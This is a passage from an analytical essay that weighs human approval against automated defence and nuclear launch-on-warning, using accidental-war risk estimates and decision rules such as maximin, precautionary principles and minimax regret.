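The tree has three kinds of false alarm. The first is the kind that led to a threat assessment conference in the NORAD records. It causes a war only if it reaches the final conference and the leader decides to fire. The second is a lesser alarm that staff cannot explain in time, which counts only during a crisis. The third is a nuclear terrorist attack that looks like an attack by the other country. Its contribution was at least ten times smaller than that of ordinary false alarms.

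For the inputs, Barrett and colleagues used ranges instead of single values:

- A crisis between the two countries has a yearly chance of 0 to 6%, most likely 2% (one Cuban Missile Crisis in 50 years), and lasts 13 to 30 days.
- False alarms occur at rates drawn from the seven NORAD years, 1977 to 1983.
- A leader who faces a false warning at the final stage fires with a probability that could be anything from 0 to 1. It averages one half in a crisis and one third in calmer times.

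The last of these is close to a guess. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one occasion when a leader had explicitly considered firing on a false warning, in Russia in 1995 after the launch of a Norwegian research rocket, and of none during a crisis. They started by treating every probability of firing as equally likely, which gives an average of one half. The one refusal to fire lowers that average to one third, and three refusals would have lowered it to one fifth.

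They ran the model 10,000 times, drawing new inputs each time. The mean probability of an accidental launch was 0.02 a year and the median was 0.009. The middle 90% of results fell between 0.0002 and 0.07. In a second version, in which leaders never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the mean was 0.01, the median was 0.003, and the middle 90% fell between 0.00001 and 0.05.

About half the risk in the main version arises during crises, although under the inputs the two countries are in a crisis less than 0.2% of the time. Dividing the yearly risk from crises, 0.01, by the average yearly chance of a crisis, about 0.027, suggests that each crisis has roughly a one-in-three chance of ending in accidental war. That seems high given that the 1962 crisis did not end in war, but one crisis is too little evidence to reject the estimate.

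The historical record is a weak check on the yearly figure too. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without an accidental war, from 1975 to 2012, rule out only yearly probabilities above 0.08, at 95% confidence. Extending the count to 2026 lowers that limit to about 0.06.

The model is more useful for comparing remedies. One is to keep missile submarines far from the other country's coast, which gives its leaders more time. In the model, staff need about three and a half minutes on average to explain a lesser alarm. About 40% of such alarms would still be unexplained after three minutes, compared with about 0.3% after 20 minutes. The median risk would fall from 0.009 to 0.005 if one country moved its submarines away, and to 0.003 if both did. The other country would have to believe that the submarines had moved, and the country that moved them could later exploit that belief by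 bringing one back for a surprise attack.

Another remedy is to lower the alert level part of the time, so that a false alarm in those periods cannot lead to a launch. The median would fall to 0.007 if one country did this half the time, and to 0.005 if both did. Each side must keep its off-alert periods secret, because otherwise the other would know when to strike.

These are historical models. Marsh described the system of the early 1980s, and Barrett and colleagues used the same seven years of alarm data because NORAD had released no newer figures. They assumed that Russian warning systems worked like American ones and that most inputs were uncorrelated. They left out China, unauthorised launches, and any effect of launch policy on the chance of a crisis. Some of their inputs are probably too high, but leaving out some ways the system could fail lowers the estimate, so they advise readers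 to rely more on the ranges and trends than on any single number.

### An interval wide enough to reverse the verdict

The 90% interval runs from 0.02% to 7%, a 350-fold range, with a median of 0.9%. Every option in Table 1 has the smallest expected loss at one of these values of p when q is 0.3: full automation at 0.02%, limited automation at 0.9%, and human approval at 7%.

The better nuclear choice also depends on where in the estimated range the true risk lies. In the model, if the United States alone gave up early launch, the risk of accidental war would fall by about half, a reduction of between 0.0001 and 0.035 a year. Suppose this also made a deliberate Russian attack more likely by 0.001 a year, and that the two wars would be equally bad. Giving up early launch would then add ten times as much risk as it removes at the low end of the range, but remove 35 times as much as it adds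 at the high end.

Expected value depends on the mean, which is 0.02. At that value, giving up early launch lowers the yearly risk by about 0.01, so the rule favours giving it up. But the mean depends on the assumed chance that a leader fires, for which there is only one relevant case. The figure of 0.001 for the effect of launch policy on deliberate attacks is also invented, since Barrett and colleagues do not estimate that effect. A planner who believes strongly in deterrence could set it at 0.02 and reach the opposite conclusion with the same model.

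### Does early launch add only mistaken launches?

Montoya and Kemp offer an argument that avoids most of these numbers. They argue that if an attack is real, the United States will retaliate whether or not it fires early, and firing early will not stop any warheads from landing on American soil. The option of early launch therefore makes a launch more likely only when the alarm is false. If they are right, riding out does as well as early launch in a real attack and better in a false alarm, so it dominates whatever the values of p and q.

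The argument holds only if enough missiles would survive an attack. Montoya and Kemp simulated four Russian attacks on the 400 silos, 10,000 times each, and made assumptions favourable to Russia: every Russian warhead worked and none disrupted another. About 205 American missiles survived an attack with one warhead per silo, and about 102 survived an attack with all of Russia's ballistic missiles. About 1,000 more warheads would remain on submarines.

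They also argue that the surviving American missiles would have fewer targets to cover. Before an attack, about 300 of the 400 missiles would be assigned to Russia's missile forces, leaving 100 for other targets. After an all-out attack, Russia would already have launched those missiles, so the 102 surviving American missiles could cover the other targets. William Odom, a White House adviser, made a similar point in 1979 when he objected that an early launch would hit "empty Soviet silos". The argument works best for an all-out attack. After a smaller one, more American missiles would survive, but more Russian silos would still be loaded.

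U.S. officials partly agree. The Pentagon said in its 2022 nuclear review that the United States does not rely on launching under attack to make its response credible. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Kadlec (2026) called the land-based missiles "highly survivable", but also praised them as the most responsive part of the nuclear force.

Missiles that survive an attack are of no use if nobody can order them to fire. In *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, Ford (2010), a former American arms-control official, thought that riding out an attack had not been a credible option for decades, and wanted sturdier command links and missile defences to make it one. With those in place, a president would have less reason to fire early, even if he or she still had the option to.

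Deterrence is the harder objection, because it concerns whether the attack happens at all. Harold Brown, later secretary of defence, argued in 1970 that the prospect of launch on warning would make an attack on the silos "relatively risky and unattractive" to Soviet planners. Under a Reagan directive, the United States would not rely on launch on warning but would leave Moscow uncertain whether it might use it. Ford defends the distinction between having the option and having a policy of using it, and describes the choice as a trade-off between the risks of deliberate and accidental war. If the option prevents even a few attacks, riding out an attack no longer dominates, and the choice again depends on the size of the two risks.

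Montoya and Kemp reply that an attacker weighs the likelihood of retaliation and the damage it would do, and that early launch changes neither when so many missiles would survive. This is convincing for an attacker who accepts their survival estimates. But an attacker who hoped to disable the American command first might still be deterred by the chance that the missiles would already have been launched.

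### Deciding after confirmation

Retired Admiral James Winnefeld, a former NORAD commander, proposed a posture called "decide under attack", which Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) defend in *Prove It Before You Use It*. A president who received a warning could order some or all of the forces to launch a delayed strike. The president would cancel the order if the warning proved false, but the forces would still carry it out if the warning was real and the president died or lost contact. Falcone and colleagues argue that merely having the option to launch early pressures a president to use it, and that a delayed order would remove this pressure.

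The proposal addresses the worry about command better than waiting does, though it also depends on enough weapons surviving. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that it adds a new danger, because an enemy could fake an attack convincingly enough to provoke the order and then cut the communications needed to cancel it. They think the delay and the backup channels make this unlikely.

The United States has not adopted the idea. Pentagon officials said in 2026 that declared nuclear policy would stay the same, according to Arms Control Today's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*. One of them, Elbridge Colby, considers a regional nuclear conflict a greater danger than a surprise mass strike, as Gulf News reports in *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026). If he is right, early launch is meant to deter the less pressing threat, while a regional conflict could cause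 the kind of crisis in which false alarms are most dangerous.

China appears to be moving towards early launch. In testimony to Congress, Gebara (2026) described a shift to launch on warning or an "early-warning counterstrike", and said that China has probably loaded missiles into more than 100 new silos. Each country that adopts such a posture adds more sensors, more false alarms and another leader with minutes to decide, none of which the 2013 estimate includes.

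Changes in the warning systems also make the old figures out of date. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that software that learns to recognise real missiles from their speed, shape and altitude could reduce false alarms, and that AI could spot a faulty sensor. The Pentagon is also developing technology to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data. A program that merges these data could become a new shared point of failure, the kind that makes Marsh's figure of 19,500 years unreliable.

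In Barrett and colleagues' model, halving the rate of false alarms cuts the risk of war by less than half, because the model gives an alarm a better chance of getting past staff who have rejected fewer before it. Falcone and colleagues expect something similar of real operators. When a system correctly reports "no attack" day after day, its operators come to trust it too much, and they may no longer be able to see the raw data that would show an alarm to be false.

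## Maximin and precautionary principles

The estimates of the probability of accidental nuclear war ranged so widely that each option in Table 1 was best for some part of the range. Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, avoids that difficulty because it does not use probabilities. The rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In Table 1 the worst losses are 100 under human approval, 300 under limited automation and 10,000 under full automation, so human approval is the maximin choice whatever p and q are.

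Maximin also picks human approval in Table 2, where the worst loss is 8,000 under human approval and 9,000 under full automation. This choice depends on state 4, in which the attack and the fault coincide. If they could never coincide, the worst loss under full automation would be 7,000, and maximin would pick full automation. The coincidence counts equally whether it happens once in a million years or every other year.

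### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi thought maximin was irrational because it ignores probability. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he imagines a New Yorker who can take a tedious, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight the next day, and the plane might crash. Maximin therefore requires taking the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however good the Chicago job is. Someone who followed maximin consistently could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

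Table 1 has the same problem. Suppose the yearly chance is 90% for a fast attack and one in a billion for a catastrophic fault. The expected loss is 90 under human approval and 9 under full automation, but maximin still picks human approval. Harsanyi accepted that maximin sometimes gives reasonable advice, but only when expected value gives much the same advice.

Sunstein defends maximin against a related charge, common among economists, that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow it. He replies that the charge assumes the chooser has probabilities, and under pure Knightian uncertainty there are none. The Chicago example is persuasive partly because everyone knows that crashes are rare. But he also thinks such uncertainty is rare. If the chooser knows that the chance of disaster lies between 0.02% and 0.05%, the charge of excessive caution has force again. The owner of a tested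 defence can usually put at least a loose bound on p.

Maximin in effect treats the world as an opponent who sees the defender's choice and then picks the worst state for it. This describes some adversaries fairly well, but not a software fault. A defender could instead be pessimistic about the attack alone, by setting q to 1 and keeping an estimate of p. The expected losses in Table 1 are then 100 for human approval, 40 + 260p for limited automation and 10 + 9,990p for full automation. Full automation is best while p is below about 0.3%, and limited automation is best from there up to about 23%. If the defender is pessimistic about the machine as well, human approval is best whatever the estimate of p.

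The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less pessimistic variant of maximin in 1951. The chooser picks a weight between 0 and 1, multiplies each option's worst loss by the weight and its best loss by one minus the weight, and adds the two. At a weight of one half, the scores in Table 1 are 50 for human approval, 151 for limited automation and 5,000 for full automation. Human approval wins at any weight above zero, because it has the smallest worst loss and no option has a best loss below its 0. The scores leave out every outcome between the best and the worst, including the loss of only 10 when an attack occurs under full automation, which is the reason for automating.

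### The worst expected loss over a range

A defender who has a range for p and q can use it without pretending to know more. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, derived a rule for this situation from axioms. The chooser starts with a set C of probabilities that the evidence does not exclude. The score of option c is its largest expected loss anywhere in the set,

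V(c) = max E[L(c)] over all (p, q) in C,

and the chooser picks the option with the smallest score. The axioms include an aversion to uncertainty, which means that a person who is indifferent between two options never objects to hedging between them.

Suppose the evidence allows any p from 0.01% to 1% and any q from 0.1 to 0.5. In Table 1 the expected loss under human approval rises with q alone, and the other two rise with both p and q, so all three are at their highest when p = 1% and q = 0.5. The scores are about 50, 24 and 105, and limited automation wins. The result depends on how much the defender claims to know:

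| Probabilities the defender allows | Human approval | Limited automation | Full automation | Choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| p = 0.1% and q = 0.3 exactly | 30 | 13.7 | 13.0 | Full automation |
| p from 0.01% to 1%, q from 0.1 to 0.5 | 50 | 24 | 105 | Limited automation |
| any p and any q | 100 | 300 | 10,000 | Human approval |

With a single pair of probabilities, the rule is the same as expected value. With every probability allowed, it is the same as maximin.

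The middle range in Table 2 gives human approval a score of 4,000 and full automation a score of about 85, so the rule reverses maximin's ranking of the two. A fault with at most a 1% chance no longer counts as much as an attack with up to a 50% chance.

Part of Harsanyi's objection still applies, because the rule uses only the top of each range. Evidence that p might be as low as one in a billion has no effect while 1% remains possible. With q up to 0.5, the rule picks full automation in Table 1 if the highest allowed p is below about 0.16%, and limited automation if it is between about 0.16% and about 10%. A dispute over whether to set that upper limit at 0.1% or 0.2% could therefore determine which option the rule picks.

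### Unknown probabilities and bad outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak separates two motives for this kind of caution in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023). One is aversion to unknown probabilities, which leads a defender who cannot determine p to act as if it were high. The other is aversion to bad outcomes, which leads a defender to give them extra weight even when p is known exactly. If a reliable test showed that p was exactly 1%, a defender averse only to unknown probabilities would go back to minimising expected loss, while one averse to bad outcomes would stay as cautious as before.

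Buchak argues that aversion to bad outcomes is a better basis for precaution than aversion to unclear probabilities. The economist Klaus Nehring (2009) also doubts the second basis, arguing in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* that when probabilities are unclear, rational choice should aim at robustness rather than at avoiding the unclear options.

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, explains how to give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the rest. The calculation starts with an option's worst loss. For each step up to the next better outcome, it subtracts the improvement multiplied by r(x), where x is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(x) = x, the result is the ordinary expected loss. A cautious person might use r(x) = x², which gives less credit for uncertain improvements.

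With q = 0.3, human approval in Table 1 has a 70% chance of losing nothing. Its weighted loss is 100 − 0.7² × 100 = 51, compared with an expected loss of 30. If p is 0.1%, the weighted loss is about 22 for limited automation and 25 for full automation, so the rule favours limited automation even though full automation has a slightly smaller expected loss. The value of p at which the choice between these two changes falls from about 0.11% to 0.08%. The shift is modest because the extra weight applies to the attack as well as the fault.

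Buchak considers maximin unreasonable because it gives no weight to any outcome except the worst. But when choosing for people whose attitudes to risk are unknown, she would use the most cautious attitude that a reasonable person could hold. She tentatively suggests that this means giving the worse half of the outcomes about five times as much weight as the better half. She has future generations in mind, and nobody can ask them what risks they would accept. A minister choosing a defence for living citizens can at least ask them, so the argument for so much caution is weaker there.

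### Weak and strong precautionary principles

Precautionary principles come from environmental law, where officials often had to decide before scientists could establish the size of a danger. The 1992 Rio Declaration told governments not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Statement, from a 1998 conference, went further and called for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if the causes are not fully established.

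Under a weak precautionary principle, uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. Under a strong one, the possibility of serious harm is itself a reason to take precautions, and some versions make taking them a duty. Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) explains that critics call the weak kind trivial and the strong kind incoherent.

The weak precautionary principle rules out some arguments about whether to automate. A vendor can't cite the lack of proof that a system will fail as a reason for refusing to put bounds on it, and an official can't cite the lack of proof that a fast attack will come as a reason for refusing all automation. But the principle doesn't rule out any option in either table.

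The philosopher Neil Manson found three parts in every version of the precautionary principle: a harm, a level of knowledge about it, and a remedy. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, argue that the Wingspread version leaves all three vague. The remedy could mean giving up the activity, making the harm less likely, limiting its size, or preparing to repair it afterwards. For an automated defence, these would be human approval, more testing, limited automation and a recovery plan, respectively. "Take precautions against a fault" could mean any of these. Turner and Hartzell also found that making the principle more precise exposed it to stronger objections.

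### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower principle in 2006. Suppose option A brings either $100 or a bullet, option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist, and nobody knows the probabilities. Gardiner thinks it reasonable to follow maximin here and choose B. The principle applies under three conditions taken from John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice:

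- The chooser has no reliable information about the probabilities.
- The chooser cares little for anything that could be gained above the minimum that maximin secures.
- The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic.

The requirement that a threat be realistic is in some tension with the requirement that its probability be unknown. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, points out that anyone who can call a threat realistic has some evidence for it, and so has at least a rough probability. He therefore takes the second requirement to mean that the probabilities are unclear. On that reading, a new automated defence meets it, because a vendor's claim of 0.01% can become 0.5% after a guess about errors in the analysis, and q depends on what an adversary decides.

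Both dangers are also realistic, as the Slammer worm showed for fast attacks and the Patriot accidents showed for serious faults. Hopster's example of an unrealistic danger is 5G phone networks ruining people's health, a fear with no credible scientific basis. Once a threat has passed the minimum test, Hopster would accept weaker evidence for precautions as the possible harm grows.

But with any minimum test, a tiny change in probability can change the decision. Suppose a defender ignores dangers with a yearly chance below one in 100,000. If p is just under that line, the defender drops the fault from Table 1, and full automation dominates both alternatives. If p is just over it, a defender using maximin chooses human approval. Hansson (1997), in *The Limits of Precaution*, found it hard to draw such a line in a principled way.

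The condition about unacceptable outcomes fits full automation in Table 1, which can cause a loss of 10,000, but it may not fit limited automation. A defender who could accept a loss of 300 has a reason to reject full automation, but would need another rule to choose between the two remaining options.

The condition about small gains is the hardest to meet. In Table 1, human approval guarantees a loss of no more than 100, and full automation could save 90 of that in an attack. A defender might care little about that saving if 100 stands for a week without email, but no government would be indifferent if it stands for a lost province. In Table 2, human approval guarantees only that the loss will not exceed 8,000, and full automation would cut the loss from an attack to 10. The condition fails when defeat is also grave, because the gain from automating is then avoiding defeat.

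Gardiner's principle therefore applies only to the easier cases. Sunstein calls it close to trivial, since everyone would pay $1 to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe. Steel adds that several decision rules agree when Gardiner's conditions hold, so the easy cases don't show which rule to follow once a precaution becomes expensive. *There is no core to precaution* rejects the search for a single rule and points instead to the varied precautions navigators take.

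Sunstein would keep the useful part of the idea by asking how much worse the worst case is and what the chooser gives up to avoid it. In Table 1, moving from full automation to human approval cuts the worst loss by 9,900 and gives up at most 90. In Table 2, the same move cuts the worst loss by 1,000 and gives up 7,990 if an attack comes and the system is sound. Maximin looks sensible in Table 1 but reckless in Table 2, and a defender can see this without estimating any probabilities. Minimax regret turns such comparisons into a formal rule.

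Sunstein's *Maximin* (2020) calls the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, but lists four conditions under which it is attractive. In two of them, ordinary cost–benefit analysis might also favour removing the worst case, which is close to Harsanyi's position. The other two are fat tails and Knightian uncertainty.

### Catastrophe on both sides

Under the strong precautionary principle, nobody should choose an option that might end in catastrophe. In Table 2, human approval might end in a loss of 8,000 and full automation in a loss of 9,000, so the principle rules out the defender's only two options.

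Manson objected to precaution against merely possible catastrophes because a precaution might itself bring catastrophe. Turner and Hartzell compare this objection to a familiar reply to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God in case unbelief leads to eternal punishment. The reply is that, for all anyone knows, God might punish people who believe for that reason. The objection is stronger in defence than in the wager, because the catastrophe being guarded against and the one the precaution might cause both have known mechanisms, and demanding better evidence would not rule out either.

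Hansson concludes that precaution must apply to the remedy as much as to the original danger. He also warns that decisions that are cautious for each part can be reckless for the whole. Suppose a company has 50 network segments, and the manager of each insists that a human approve any shutdown because an automatic one could halt local work. Each manager has protected one segment from that disruption, but a fast worm could now infect all 50 before anyone approves a shutdown.

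Sunstein argues that eliminating a worst case may impose high costs and risks, give up large benefits, or create new risks of unknown size. Human approval in Table 2 has all three problems, though the first two largely overlap. The defender stays exposed to a loss of 8,000 that automation would have almost entirely prevented. Slow responses may also invite attacks, raising q by an unknown amount. Sunstein adds that someone who faces many remote catastrophes and follows maximin could spend so much on removing one of them that nothing is left for likelier dangers, even those with a 90% chance of occurring.

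Precautionary reasoning can also be applied to threats from an enemy. After the attacks of September 2001, US Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly argued that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government should respond as though it were certain. The journalist Ron Suskind called this the "one percent doctrine".

Suppose that in Table 1 a fast attack has a 1% chance and a catastrophic fault has a 0.1% chance. A defender who follows the doctrine treats the attack as certain and expects to lose 100 under human approval, about 40 under limited automation and 20 under full automation, and so chooses full automation. At the actual 1% chance of attack, the expected losses are 1, about 2.7 and about 10 respectively, which makes full automation the worst choice.

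A safety engineer could apply the same doctrine to a machine with a 1% chance of a catastrophic fault, treating the fault as certain and so ruling out full automation. If the defender treats both dangers as certain, the losses are 100, 300 and 10,000, the same figures that maximin uses. The doctrine favours automation only if the defender applies it to the enemy but not to the machine.

### Steel's replies

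Supporters of precaution have tried several ways to avoid the contradiction, including requiring a minimum level of evidence before the principle applies. Steel replies that the contradiction returns whenever the dangers of the precaution meet the same requirement. In Table 2, those dangers could meet it.

The philosopher Per Sandin proposed judging a precaution within a context where one danger stands out. On his view, a doctor who prescribes antibiotics before surgery is taking a precaution against infection, even though overuse can breed resistant bacteria. Steel sees no justification for disregarding plausible and serious side effects. A defence ministry would make this mistake if it considered only the danger from the enemy, as would a safety office that considered only the danger from the automated system.

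Another argument is that the duty not to cause harm outweighs the duty to prevent it. This appeals in automated defence because the defender's own system causes the fault, while somebody else carries out the attack. Steel rejects the argument in the case of environmental rules, since a government that regulates is also acting and may also do harm. His reply is weaker against a defender who simply keeps human approval, which looks more like refraining than acting. But a defender who thinks it worse to cause a disaster than to suffer one doesn't need a separate principle, and can instead put a larger number in the table for the fault.

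Steel's own solution has three parts. First, uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction against a serious threat. Second, the harm, the evidence and the remedy can vary from case to case. Third, the precaution must be proportionate, which Steel defines by two tests. "Consistency" requires that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution does not also recommend against it. "Efficiency" requires the chooser to prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test. If no version can consistently recommend a pre-emptive war, such as the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the principle cannot justify that war.

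"Avoid any option that might end in catastrophe" fails the consistency test in Table 2, because it recommends against both options and so cannot justify either. A version with a probability threshold might be "avoid any option with at least a 10% yearly chance of catastrophe". If q is 30% and p is 1%, this version rules out human approval and allows full automation. If the values are swapped, it does the opposite. If both are 30%, it rules out both options. Lowering the threshold to 0.5% would also rule out both in the first two cases, and Steel's rule against paralysis is a reason not to set it that low. His approach can give an answer, but the defender needs at least rough values of p and q.

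A defender facing the options in Table 1 could adopt the version "avoid any option that might lose more than 1,000". This rules out full automation and permits the other two options, so the defender has to choose between those on efficiency. Limited automation loses 2 more than the other permitted option in a quiet year and 60 less in a year with a fast attack. Setting faults aside, it loses less on average if a fast attack comes more often than about once in 30 years.

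### Peterson's impossibility results

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson raised the more basic problem that a precautionary principle, when stated precisely, may contradict other reasonable conditions on choice. Stewart (2024) explains and extends two of Peterson's proofs in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*.

One of them concerns a principle that compares options only by their chance of catastrophe. The option with the smaller chance is better, and options with equal chances are equally acceptable. Peterson combines this with the condition that, other things being equal, an option improves when its worse outcomes become less likely. Suppose two defences each have a 2% yearly chance of catastrophe. The first has a 1.5% chance of losing a city and a 0.5% chance of losing the whole country. The second has a 0.5% chance of losing a city and a 1.5% chance of losing the whole country.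 The principle treats the defences as equally acceptable, but the condition makes the first one better, so the two contradict each other.

A supporter could avoid this problem by dropping the clause about equal chances, as Stewart acknowledges. The remaining rule still gives an answer in Table 2. Since both options can end in catastrophe, the defender should choose full automation if p is below q and human approval if p is above q. Maximising expected value leads to nearly the same choices there.

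The other proof uses a weaker principle, which Peterson thought no advocate of precaution could reasonably reject. Suppose two options each have one possible catastrophic outcome, the two catastrophes are equally bad, and neither is negligibly unlikely. If one catastrophe is sufficiently more likely than the other, the chooser should take the option with the less likely one. Peterson sets this principle against a condition that lets a better chance of good outcomes make up for some increase in the chance of catastrophe.

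Suppose one defence has a 1% chance of catastrophe and another has a 3% chance, but the riskier one stops nearly all the smaller attacks that the safer one lets through. The principle rules out the riskier defence. Someone who allows trade-offs will accept the riskier one if the smaller attacks would do enough damage.

Thomas Boyer-Kassem replied in 2017 that Peterson's assumptions excluded the cases for which people want a precautionary principle. Peterson assumed that a chooser can rank all outcomes, including fatal ones against non-fatal ones. In many of the hardest decisions, the chooser cannot rank all the outcomes or compare all the likelihoods. Steel had objected that nobody could say, except arbitrarily, how much extra benefit would exactly offset a given increase in the chance of catastrophe.

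Stewart answers these objections by assuming less:

1. The chooser need not rank all the options. It is enough that, from any set of options, the chooser finds at least one acceptable.
2. Some events may be impossible to compare in likelihood.
3. No benefit has to offset a danger exactly. There need only be one pair of options, both with a non-negligible chance of the same catastrophe, for which the chooser finds the clearly riskier one acceptable.

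The weaker principle makes the riskier option in any such pair unacceptable, which contradicts the third assumption, that the chooser accepts at least one of these riskier options.

The proof is short because the principle and the third assumption nearly contradict each other. It still shows that Boyer-Kassem cannot save the principle by appealing to unknown probabilities and values that resist comparison. An advocate of the principle has to hold that no benefit, however large, can justify a clear increase in a non-negligible chance of catastrophe. Nassim Taleb and colleagues accept something close to this for losses that nobody can recover from. As a general rule for defence, it would be very hard to follow, because it would rule out a system with a clearly higher chance of catastrophe even if the alternative let through a damaging attack every week.

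Buchak's weighting gives the worst outcomes more weight than expected value does. It avoids the problem because a large enough benefit elsewhere can still outweigh them.

Stewart describes a rule in which trade-offs come first and precaution second. It keeps only the options that have the lowest expected loss under at least one allowed combination of probabilities, then picks the one whose highest expected loss is lowest. In Table 1, with p from 0.01% to 1% and q from 0.1 to 0.5, human approval never has the lowest expected loss, so the rule discards it. The rule then picks limited automation, whose highest expected loss is 24, over full automation, whose highest is 105.

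Paul Bartha and colleagues reverse the order, avoiding catastrophe first and considering expected value second. In Table 1, the result depends on which losses count as catastrophic. If only the loss of 10,000 does, full automation is ruled out, and limited automation has the lowest expected loss of the remaining options. If the loss of 300 also counts, only human approval remains. In Table 2, with the same ranges for p and q, either order leads to full automation, because a fault is at most a tenth as likely as an attack.

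## Minimax regret

The rule now called minimax regret counts a forgone saving as a loss. In Table 2, for example, maximin gives up a saving of 7,990 if an attack comes and the system is sound. Savage (1951) proposed the rule in *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, a review of a book by Wald. He called maximin "ultrapessimistic" and suggested judging each option by how far it falls short of the best option in the same state.

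The regret of option c in state s is

R(c, s) = L(c, s) − min L(d, s),

where the minimum runs over every available option d. The rule finds each option's largest regret over all the states and picks the option for which that figure is smallest.

Regret in this sense is a calculated quantity, not a feeling. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, trace a separate theory, about the feeling, to a 1982 paper by Bell, in which people accept a somewhat lower average return to avoid finding out later that another choice would have been better. A minister may dread being blamed for a machine's error far more than for an enemy's attack, but R(c, s) is the same for a shortfall of 7,000 whatever its cause. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, suggests a more concrete reading in which, if a government had to compensate people for every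 wrong decision, its largest regret would be the biggest bill it could face.

### Regret in the two tables

In Table 1, human approval is worse than the best option only in state 2, where it loses 100 and full automation loses 10. Its largest regret is therefore 90. Limited automation has a largest regret of 300 and full automation 10,000, both in state 3, where human approval would have lost nothing. Human approval is therefore the best choice under minimax regret, as it is under maximin.

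In Table 2 the two rules disagree. The regrets are:

| Option | State 1: no attack, sound | State 2: attack, sound | State 3: no attack, fault | State 4: attack and fault | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human approval | 0 | 7,990 | 0 | 0 | 7,990 |
| Full automation | 0 | 0 | 7,000 | 1,000 | 7,000 |

Minimax regret picks full automation. It differs from maximin because of state 4, which determines maximin's choice. The defender loses at least 8,000 in that state under every option, so the wrong choice adds only 1,000 to the loss. Minimax regret weights each state by how much the choice matters in it, so a disaster that strikes under every option gets little weight.

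Anderson and Zachary count this as one of the rule's two main attractions for planners, the other being that it needs no probabilities. They argue that it seems foolish to let a tiny improvement in one disaster decide the choice if that means giving up large improvements elsewhere. As a practical benefit, the defender can also leave out of the table any harm from an attack that no choice of defence could prevent, such as damage to an ally, because it cancels when one loss is subtracted from another.

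They also ran a small test of the two rules, with three options, two equally likely states, and losses drawn at random between 0 and 1. The average loss was 0.343 under maximin and 0.329 under minimax regret, about 4% lower. The test included no rare catastrophes.

Minimax regret and maximin also differ in how they use test results. Savage complained that a follower of maximin may have to act "as though he were in complete ignorance" however much evidence comes in. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, describes a medical trial that compares two treatments on groups of equal size. Following minimax regret comes close to choosing whichever treatment did better. The data do not affect the maximin choice, because a trial can make a bad state look unlikely but seldom rules it out. A defender who pays for trials of an automated system and then applies maximin may be wasting the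 money.

### How an unchosen option can reverse the choice

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised the best-known objection to minimax regret in 1954. The rule may select one of four strategies, then select a different one when a strategy it had not selected becomes unavailable. Chernoff thought that an undesirable strategy should not influence the choice among the others, a condition decision theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

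Suppose the defender in Table 2 could also strike first. If no attack was coming, the strike starts a needless war and the loss is 8,200. If one was coming, the strike prevents most of the damage and the loss is 500. People would order the strike, so a fault in the automated system makes no difference to it. The losses in the four states are 8,200, 500, 8,200 and 500, and the regrets become:

| Option | State 1: no attack, sound | State 2: attack, sound | State 3: no attack, fault | State 4: attack and fault | Largest regret |
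|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human approval | 0 | 7,990 | 0 | 7,500 | 7,990 |
| Full automation | 0 | 0 | 7,000 | 8,500 | 8,500 |
| First strike | 8,200 | 490 | 8,200 | 0 | 8,200 |

Human approval now has the smallest maximum regret. Adding the option to strike first has switched the choice from full automation back to human approval, even though the defender does not strike first. Under maximin, the new option changes nothing, because human approval has the smallest worst loss with or without it (8,000, against 9,000 and 8,200 for the other two options).

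The reversal comes from the same focus on avoidable losses that makes the rule attractive. With only two options, the disaster in state 4 was unavoidable, so the rule gave it almost no weight. The strike would hold the loss in that state to 500, so most of the 9,000 lost under full automation becomes avoidable. One can argue that being caught in the worst state with a faulty machine is a bigger mistake than it seemed if a much better response exists. But here the defender has no intention of using that response.

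Minimax regret gives circular preferences when the options are compared in pairs. Full automation beats human approval (a maximum regret of 7,000 against 7,990), the first strike beats full automation (8,200 against 8,500), and human approval beats the first strike (7,500 against 8,200). A committee that voted on two options at a time could therefore end up with any of the three, depending on the order. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) concludes more generally that no single ranking can represent a regret minimiser's preferences. In its example, a player with four possible actions is indifferent between three of them, but when one of those three is withdrawn, she is no longer indifferent between the other two.

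Anderson and Zachary worry about manipulation, for instance when a planner chooses between projects from competing firms. Similarly, an official who opposed automating the defence could defeat the proposal by getting a first strike added to the list of options. If a lawyer then ruled the strike illegal, it would come off the list and automation would again be the minimax regret choice, even though nobody had planned to order the strike.

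### Replies to Chernoff

Manski replies that violating independence of irrelevant alternatives matters only if it makes someone worse off. If minimax regret picks a single option, no other option dominates it. The economist Amartya Sen similarly argued in 1993 that judging a decision rule by such axioms requires looking at the context, though others, including Ken Binmore, have sided with Chernoff.

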